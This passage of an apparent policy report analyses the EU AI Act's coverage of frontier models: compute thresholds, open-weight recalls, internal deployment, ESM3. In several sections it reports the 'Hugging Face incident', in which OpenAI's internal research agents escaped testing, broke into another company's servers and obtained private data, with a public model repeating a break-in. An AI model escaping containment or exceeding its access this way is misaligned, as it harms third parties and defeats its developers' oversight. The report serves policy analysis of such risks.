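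EU competition law bans companies from abusing a dominant position (Article 102 of the Treaty), but not from holding one. A company that becomes dominant because its research is better does not break this rule. Merger control applies when one company gains lasting control over another. The Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained such control over OpenAI, despite investing billions of dollars in it. The Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest technology companies, covers services such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but does not list AI models as a separate category.

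### Decisions handed over a little at a time

People could also lose influence without any company or ruler taking it from them, and without any AI model seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. Competition pushes each organisation to rely on AI, since a firm whose managers check every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that skips those checks.

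The best evidence concerns small steps in this process. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused part of the drop.

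In another example, several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen as researchers turn to AI agents, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions. Each researcher presumably just wanted a quicker answer, but people at the company now have fewer occasions to explain its systems to each other.

That is still far from a society that people no longer steer. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people at the company still set the research priorities. Societies have also handed many tasks to machines, such as arithmetic and navigation, without losing control of anything important. The worry depends on whether AI takes over judgement as well as tasks, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

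In an essay summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, says the central question is whether people will remain able to understand and control increasingly sophisticated AI systems. He recommends the EU's risk-based approach as the most sustainable answer.

EU law mainly protects human influence over individual decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. From December 2027, the AI Act will require human oversight of systems on its high-risk list. A bank could meet both requirements for every loan it makes and still end up with no employee who knows how to assess one without the software. The Code's definition of loss of control would not help much either, because it concerns the ability to direct,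 modify or shut down a model. The bank could shut its model down at any time, but it would need another to keep assessing loans.

### Why duties on one provider and one model fit badly

Article 55 works best when a danger comes from a particular model, so the provider can find it by testing and reduce it by changing the model. This is roughly the case when a model helps someone make nerve agents, but much less so when the damage depends on how many people use AI, what they use it for and which other models are involved.

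Suppose ten companies each supply a tenth of the AI assistants that a country's public administration relies on. If one withdrew its model, officials would switch to the other nine, and the administration would be just as dependent on AI as before. Each provider could therefore truthfully report that its own model makes almost no difference to this dependence, even though the ten models together cause it. Air pollution raises the same problem. EU environmental law limits both what individual factories may emit and the total amount of a pollutant in the air, and it makes governments responsible for meeting the limits on the total. The AI Act has no equivalent limit on the combined effect of many models.

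A provider that compares each model only with the previous one may find a small change every time, so no single assessment shows the total. The same problem arises with help for biological attacks. Gradual harms also do not fit easily with the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because cheap and older models contribute to them too.

A rule that restricts one model may do little to slow automated research as a whole, even inside one company. In August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by 59.2 percent, but OpenAI found that increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the decline, so the total hardly fell. The restriction may still have made the research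 safer, since the other models did not have the same capabilities.

Providers also have weak incentives to look for these harms. A company has good reason to prevent its model from helping terrorists, because that would badly damage its business. But these harms can come from widespread reliance on its products and a growing lead over its rivals, both of which its investors hope for.

### What the military exclusion removes

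States could misuse concentrated power more dangerously than companies could, but the AI Act excludes much of what states do. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army, an intelligence service or a private contractor. The Act also leaves national security to the member states, as Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires.

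The exclusion removes autonomous weapons, AI for selecting targets and the analysis software of intelligence agencies from the Act. It also means that the ban on manipulation in Article 5 does not apply to a system that a state uses solely in a psychological operation that counts as defence. Human oversight of such systems depends on national law, the laws of war and agreements between governments.

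The word "exclusively" limits the Act's military exclusion. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act covers the system but not the army's use of it. A system built for the military also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for ordinary policing (recital 24). This limit is hard to enforce because the government that would have to admit the change of purpose can often classify the evidence.

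The AI Act's military and national security exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, so a provider that sells a model on the open market keeps its duties under Articles 53 and 55 even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. Its risk assessment should in principle cover the model's general behaviour, but the provider may not know how the ministry uses it. A model that a state develops only for its armed forces would probably fall outside the Act altogether, either because no one places it on the market or because it is a matter of national security. The AI Office would then have no authority over the kind of model that Davidson and his co-authors fear most.

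### Is this the AI Act's business?

One can reasonably argue that the AI Act should leave most of these harms to other laws. The Act originated as a product-safety law, and the officials who enforce it specialise in the risks of models. Competition authorities know how to define a market and can block mergers or order a company to change its conduct, and finance supervisors can halt trading. How much of public life to automate is a political decision, and it would be strange to ask OpenAI or Google to make it in a risk assessment. A vague duty to prevent "disempowerment" could also let regulators object to any product that people find useful.

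This argument is largely right for manipulation. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees the Digital Services Act as the primary framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to elections and minors. She would keep the AI Act for duties on the model itself, since the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers train models. She sees the main gap as between two Commission teams, the AI Office and the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and wants them to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

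Legislators took a similar view in recital 118 of the AI Act. When a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, its provider's risk-management duties under the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the assessment considers how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. For example, a model's false answer that may mislead one person can mislead millions if a search engine shows it at the top of the page. Teams that assess the model and the search engine separately could miss this risk.

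The argument is weakest for automated research. The Digital Services Act covers services that people use, and a company's internal research is not one. Competition law could eventually deal with a company that abused its lead, but it is slow. The Commission opened its investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010, and the last appeal ended in 2024. If METR's central estimate for Anthropic is right and the pace holds, a company could make as much progress in those 14 years as it would have made in 28 years at the old rate.

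## Which models fall under the strictest rules?

A provider must assess and reduce large-scale risk under Article 55 only if its model counts as having systemic risk. The provider usually has to determine this before anyone knows what the model can do, so legislators relied mainly on training compute, which a company can estimate in advance. In recital 111, they called compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities and acknowledged that people may understand a model's abilities better after its release.

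### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A model falls into this class automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and that period can begin before training does. Legislators reasoned that training takes considerable planning, so a provider can work out its total training compute early (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run starts, reported to two significant figures with a description of the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, even after the model's release.

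When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, so the most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must prove this, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Its Article 55 duties apply while the Commission decides, and the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

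The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include the model's size, its training data and compute, its types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. Under the only criterion with a numerical threshold, the Commission must presume a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. Six months after designation or later, the provider may ask for a reassessment, but only if it gives new reasons.

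A very efficient model could match the best ones with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 51 would cover it immediately, because the test is capability, and compute only creates a presumption of it. But in the European Commission's view, only the compute thresholds currently trigger the duty to notify. The provider of such a model could therefore have duties under Article 55 without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

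### Counting the operations

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

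The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them each time, and only those add to the count. A model with a trillion parameters can therefore stay below the threshold:

| Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
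| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes, barely |
| 50 billion (of 1 trillion) | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | No |

A provider can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

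The European Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error in compute estimates. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and its estimate would still be acceptable.

The total includes the compute used for the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests and failed experiments whose results it discards.

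### Where compute and danger part ways

Recital 111 counts only computation before deployment. But many models now reason at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the table wrote a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand, answering would take roughly a thousand times as much computation, but its official training compute would stay at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had far more computing power for reasoning than the company's customers can use. The Commission could still designate such a model, since the model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", according to the Commission's guidance on AI agents.

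Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates a larger gap. The European Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of which were generated by the 200-billion-parameter model in the table. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the trillion tokens adds about 4 × 10²³. The small model's total is about a fifth of the threshold, even if it has learned much of what the larger one can do.

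This exclusion is defensible as an accounting rule. If each model's total included the compute used to train the models it learned from, even a tiny model could end up in the strictest class. But the exclusion makes compute a poor guide to what a distilled model can do, so the Commission would have to rely on capability tests.

A similar problem arises when a company modifies someone else's model. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties in Article 55. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to *Generally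 Speaking* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

For the 200-billion-parameter model, the rule's threshold for a modification is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Retraining the model on 10 million tokens, which could be enough to weaken its refusals, takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 330,000 times less. The rule measures how much training someone has added, but even a small amount can make a model much more dangerous if it removes the safeguards.

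The European Commission describes the one-third figure as only an indicator. Its underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards has become its provider, but it would have to depart from its own one-third threshold. It justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of refusals.

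Some changes involve no training, such as giving a model better tools or connecting it to a database of software flaws. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions from research, regulation and technical standards and found that the line between a model and a system is often unclear. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treating everything around it as part of the system. This would make it easier to tell who has changed what. It would also let a company make an AI product much more capable without modifying the model in the legal sense.

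### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

Specialised models can fall outside the strictest rules for a different reason, since only general-purpose models can belong to the strictest class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines how this requirement affects ESM3, a family of models from the company EvolutionaryScale.

ESM3 works with a protein's sequence of building blocks, three-dimensional shape and biological function. A user supplies some of this information, such as part of the sequence and the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and compare thousands of variants on a computer before testing a few in the laboratory. This could speed up work on vaccines and treatments, but it could also help someone design a harmful protein or one that evades medical countermeasures.

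Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They conclude that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did not test them in experiments. They acknowledge that their scheme simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding detection. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The case for regulating ESM3 is therefore that someone should have to investigate the risk, as Article 55 requires.

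The family has versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues give the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that figure seems to belong to the largest. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. One pass through the same data takes about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest version, so a little more than two passes would produce the published figure.

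This correction weakens part of their argument. They state that even the smallest version is well above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's usual threshold for a general-purpose model, but that version is probably well below it. The largest version is above 10²³ FLOP but only about a ninth of 10²⁵.

Generality is a bigger obstacle than compute. The Act requires "significant generality" but leaves open whether a model can be general within a single field. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, which would favour counting ESM3 as general. But the typical examples in recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video.

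The Commission's guidelines resolve this ambiguity in favour of excluding ESM3. They treat generating language, or turning text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason about many subjects. ESM3 generates protein sequences. The guidelines also normally exclude models that only simulate physical systems, and even a model that writes song lyrics if it can do little besides generate music. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines leave no clear way to classify ESM3 as general-purpose.

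Yet Annex XIII gives "biological sequences" as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider when it designates a model. Legislators evidently had biology in mind, but they let the Commission apply these criteria only to general-purpose models. A protein model's inputs and outputs could therefore count towards designation, but the model may be too narrow for the Commission to designate it at all.

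The quickest remedy Qureshi and colleagues propose is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly so that it can designate ESM3. The Commission could do this because the guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions. But EvolutionaryScale could argue in court that a tool that works only with proteins is the opposite of general-purpose, and it would have a good case on the ordinary meaning of the term. Amending Article 51 to let the Commission designate specialised models directly would be slower but legally much safer.

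### Does the threshold catch too many models?

Most of the political pressure has come from the opposite direction. Legislators settled on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, when very few companies could train at that scale. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still attributed models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies". The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports second-hand that more than 30 models are already above it, based on a count by the research group Epoch AI.

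Training at this scale has also become fairly cheap. Under the same assumptions, reaching the threshold takes about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $11 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. Many companies far from the frontier can afford this.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who takes AI risk seriously, also supported revising it.

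The complaint is largely right by the Act's logic. If the leading models are trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will rarely match them. Its provider could rebut the presumption, but would have to comply with Article 55 until the Commission agreed.

The complaint is much weaker as an argument about danger. Better training methods let developers get more capability from the same compute, so a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can probably do more harm than a 2023 model trained with the same amount. The models of mid-2025 helped novices answer questions about dangerous biology, and they did not lose that ability when better models appeared. Recital 111 gives two reasons for adjusting the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, to keep catching models with the same abilities, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only a few leading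 companies.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, the figure California uses, would exempt the 200-billion-parameter model in the table from the presumption. This would do little harm if the model were mediocre, but it would matter a great deal if the developer had trained it unusually well or taught it to reason at length. Before raising the threshold, the Commission would need a reliable way to identify the dangerous models that the presumption would no longer cover.

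The Commission has not committed to a new compute threshold. Its Joint Research Centre (2025) published expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. These may be the criteria in Annex XIII, which could catch dangerous models below the threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review". It was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), so the original figure was in place when the Commission's enforcement powers began six days later.

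### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model. The Act exempts providers of some of these models from the two documentation duties in Article 53 and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. These exemptions do not apply to models in the systemic-risk tier.

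To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the model's parameters and use a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires large companies to buy a separate licence. The provider also must not charge for access or show advertisements to people who need its platform to reach the model. It may verify users' identities for safety reasons, and its licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

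The European Commission confirms that all three exemptions stop applying once a model counts as having systemic risk. The reason for them is that openness already makes a model transparent and useful for research. But openness does little to reduce catastrophic risk, because publishing the parameters lets anyone misuse the model as well as inspect it.

Providers of open-weight models must also comply with Article 55. They cannot filter requests when the model runs on someone else's computer, so they have to rely on safeguards built into the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and on deciding whether to publish the model at all.

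Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability in the EU (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also require a provider to recall a model. These powers work well for a model that runs only on its provider's computers, because the provider can switch off access for everyone in the EU within minutes.

Suppose instead that 50,000 people have downloaded the model before the Commission orders its recall. The provider can remove the file from its own website and ask hosting platforms to do the same, but it cannot delete the downloaded copies, many of which are outside the EU. Anyone who has a copy can upload it again under another name. Most of these people have no duties as providers, so the recall order does not bind them. A recall would still make the model harder to find and might keep it out of commercial products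 in Europe, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker.

Legislators explained in recital 112 that early notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. The AI Office can use the time before release to ask about the provider's tests and safeguards. But notification does not oblige the provider to wait for an answer, so it could publish the parameters the day after notifying.

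## Do the rules reach a model that is never released in the EU?

Every duty in Chapter V falls on a company that places a model on the EU market. AI companies also use their models themselves, usually before selling them and sometimes without ever selling them, which researchers call internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its release. The Act does not explicitly include or exclude internal deployment, so whether it applies depends on how several definitions are read together.

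A model can be more dangerous inside the company that developed it than outside. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often do their own research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may also have permission to change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

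### The provisions against coverage

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to AI systems when a provider places them on the Union market or puts them into service, but to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), placing a model on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. In the ordinary sense of the word, a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone.

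Article 3(63) excludes models from its definition of a general-purpose model while a company uses them for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, so Article 55 does not apply to a model at this stage, however capable it is.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The Act therefore does not govern dangerous tests that a company runs on an unfinished model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out a recruitment tool on actual applicants.

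In a 2026 analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu, Zhang Ying argues that these provisions together leave a structural gap because legislators pictured a model as a finished product. On that reading, a company could run the most capable model in the world for years without any duties under Chapter V.

### The provisions for coverage

The opposing argument starts with AI systems. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service by supplying it for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Suppose a US company gives engineers in its Dublin office a coding agent that it does not sell. The agent is an AI system, and the company has supplied it for its own use in the Union, so it has put the agent into service.

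Recital 97 extends this to the model. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The company with the Dublin office would therefore be a provider under Chapter V. Articles 3(63) and 2(8) would no longer exempt it, because they cover only the time before the model is placed on the market. The argument would apply to most internal models, since employees can't do much with a model until it has tools and an interface.

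But recital 97 also exempts providers from the duties for models when they use their own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exception would normally cover a model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings, but not one that decides which customers to ban.

The exception for harmless internal processes narrows the Act's coverage, but it is also the best evidence that the Act covers some internal use. Legislators would have had no reason to add it if all internal processes were already outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines support this reading. Their examples of placing a model on the market, which the law firm Freshfields lists, include cloud services, app stores, and use in internal processes that are essential to a product or affect the rights of people in the Union.

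For the most capable internal models, the answer depends largely on whether AI research is "essential for providing a product". Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. The Commission could argue that the next product would not exist without the model that wrote its code. A company could reply that it could keep selling its current chatbot without its research model. The company's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "providing", which suggests running a service more than developing the next one. A model that maintains the live service would be essential on either reading.

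### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems, along with their output, if a company built and uses them for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Unlike the exemption for testing, this one does not end when the company starts using the model. If automating AI research counted as scientific research, a company could therefore automate its AI research indefinitely without coming under the Act.

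Pistillo considers the exemption narrow. A general-purpose model that also answers customers' emails has more than one purpose, and recital 25 keeps other systems used for research within the Act. The recital also separates "product-oriented" research from scientific research. Pistillo distinguishes the two by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which has lighter rules for scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year. On this analogy, studying a small model trained to misbehave would be scientific, while improving a training method or getting more computation from each chip would be product-oriented.

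The analogy is weak because computing has no obvious counterpart to a tonne of chemicals. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that the EU's data protection law counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. An AI company could argue that discovering a new way to train models is science, even if the discovery is later used in a product. The words "sole purpose" set a firmer limit, because a company that uses a model to build the next one it will sell also has a commercial purpose.

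### Where Pistillo's reading is weakest

Pistillo concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment, except for scientific research and work done before any deployment. He offers two ways to bring models within the Act's scope.

One way to apply the rules to a model never released in the EU is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a company's own business. Pistillo admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Also, under the Blue Guide, a product that a company makes for its own use generally does not count as placed on the market unless the relevant law covers own use. The AI Act expressly covers own use for systems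 but not for models.

Pistillo finds the argument from recital 97 more persuasive. Its weakest step is using a recital to extend an article. The Court of Justice accepts that recitals can help interpret a law, but not that they can override its articles. Pistillo relies on this rule when he rejects wording in recital 109 that would widen the research exemption. A judge who agreed with him there might also refuse to let recital 97 widen the scope of Article 2.

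He also gives too little weight to the exception for purely internal processes, which he quotes only in a footnote. If a court relied on recital 97, it would presumably apply the whole recital. The Act would then cover only those internal models that are essential to a product or affect people's rights, which could be far fewer than "most".

Pistillo adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weak models but not the strongest models. This is less odd than it sounds, because the Act's rules for systems depend mainly on what a system does. A company that sorts job applications with its own software has duties even if the model inside is mediocre. It would still be odd for a law about large-scale risk to exclude a model because its developer considered it too dangerous to sell.

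### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compare the AI Act with laws and proposals in the United States and find the same three gaps in all of them, including uncertainty about scope. They contrast the AI Act's exemption for research in Article 2(8) with its reference to own use in Article 3(11), and warn that companies could present ordinary operations as research.

The rules also rely on assessments made at particular moments. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools every week without a product launch that would prompt a reassessment. The Code requires a new assessment when capabilities change significantly, but Kwon and Casper object that the company decides what is significant.

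The last is a lack of information. Customers, journalists and competitors can examine a product, while regulators may not know that an internal model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where inspectors work on site. They describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to begin oversight but can get it only through oversight. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the public first learned of OpenAI's escaped agents from an announcement by their victim.

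The paper's treatment of the Code is its weakest part. It describes the Code as an attempt to close the gap in scope by making signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code cannot bring a model under the Act if the Act leaves that model out. The problem of constant change is also less specific to internal use than the paper suggests, because companies frequently update their public chatbots too.

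### The separate duty to assess a model before selling it

The uncertainty about internal deployment concerns models that a company does not sell. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU must start assessing its risks well before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter explain. Signatories of the Code promise to assess the model throughout its life.

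Two identical models can therefore have different legal positions while still in the same laboratory. The provider must assess a model intended for sale during training, but may have no such duty for one it does not intend to sell, even if employees use it every day.

The arrangement could also free a company from Article 55 just after it learns why its model needs oversight. Suppose the company trains a model for sale, finds in its assessment that the model is too dangerous to release, and keeps it for its own researchers. Under the Code, the company should also stop using the model if the risk is unacceptable. But it could argue that it never became the model's provider, because it never placed the model on the market, and that Article 55 therefore does not apply.

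Plans are also hard for outsiders to check. A developer could call a model a research project until shortly before deciding to sell it. The duty to notify the Commission partly limits this, but on the narrow reading of the Act, that duty too applies only to models the developer intends to place on the market.

### The model that broke into Hugging Face

An unreleased research model, which OpenAI described as "internal-only", carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. Starting from that description, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume the rules exempt models they keep in-house. She considers the question especially important for AI that builds its own successors, since companies may do much of that work with internal models.

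This is right as a general warning, since a company whose European staff rely on an internal model could well have duties under Article 3(11) and recital 97. But the argument is weak where it infers that a model is in service inside the company because it stays there. In July, the agents were taking a security test, and Article 2(8) exempts testing. The case for coverage would be much stronger if OpenAI had also given the research model to staff in one of its EU offices as an everyday tool.

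According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

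This argument requires showing both that the testing exemption no longer applies and that the Act does, which are separate questions. The Commission has a reasonable case that the exemption no longer applies, because breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as testing one's own model. But losing the exemption does not bring the model within Article 2(1). OpenAI did not supply the model to anyone in the course of a commercial activity, and an escaped agent is not in use "for its intended purpose", as Article 3(11) requires. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that OpenAI had put the agent into service.

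EU rules on dangerous microbes set containment requirements for laboratories, and these apply before anything escapes. The AI Act has no equivalent requirements for a company that tests a model it will never sell.

The Commission could find some support in recital 97, because its exception for internal processes applies only if people's rights are unaffected, and the agents obtained private data. But this argument works only if OpenAI had already put a system containing the model into service in the Union. A fine would be especially vulnerable in court, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties.

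A safer legal argument relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that repeated one of the break-ins. If it was on the EU market at the time, Article 55 required OpenAI to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including those from versions with fewer safeguards that OpenAI ran internally. The Commission would not have to prove anything about the research model before asking why OpenAI had failed to contain GPT-5.6 Sol.

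The research model might even count in law as the same model as a released product. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If OpenAI developed both from the same run, placing the product on the market would bring both under the Act. The research model is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with a shared pre-training run but does not establish one.

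Constantin reports that the AI Office's first requests to providers of the most advanced models cover, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. A provider with at least one model on the EU market would find it hard to refuse to answer questions about that model, though it could still object to questions about its other models.

### A model that automates research outside Europe

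Suppose a US company trains a model, runs it only in American data centres and lets only American staff use it. The model designs and trains its successor, which the company later sells worldwide. The company has not supplied the research model on the EU market or put a system into service for its own use in the EU. The argument from recital 97 therefore fails, whether or not the research is essential to a product.

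The Act might also apply through Article 2(1)(c), which covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Pistillo's example is a foreign company that sends an internal system's research results to its staff in Europe, who then use them. Applying the Act to such a company is a fair reading of the text, and it would prevent companies from avoiding the Act simply by keeping their computers abroad.

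Even if Article 2(1)(c) brings the system within the Act, few obligations follow. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, in Article 55, applies to providers of models, and Article 2(1)(c) covers only systems. To apply Article 55, the Commission would still have to show that the company had placed the model on the market. A system that does AI research is not on the Act's high-risk list either.

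If engineers in Dublin also used the research model, the company would be in the same position as the company with the Dublin coding agent, and the Commission would have an arguable case that the Act applies. The company could avoid this by refusing those engineers access, but the model would be no less capable or better guarded. The Act's coverage would then depend on whether anyone in Dublin used the model, which has almost nothing to do with the risk.

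The AI Office might still learn something about the research model from the report on the successor. When a signatory of the Code places a model with systemic risk on the market, its report to the AI Office must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and whether the model itself helps to develop or oversee others. The report could reveal that a company has automated much of its research. But if the main danger were the speed of the research, the report would come late, because the successor would already be finished.

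### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview was harder to classify, because Anthropic neither released it generally nor kept it to itself. In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic named eleven partners, all based in the United States: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access.

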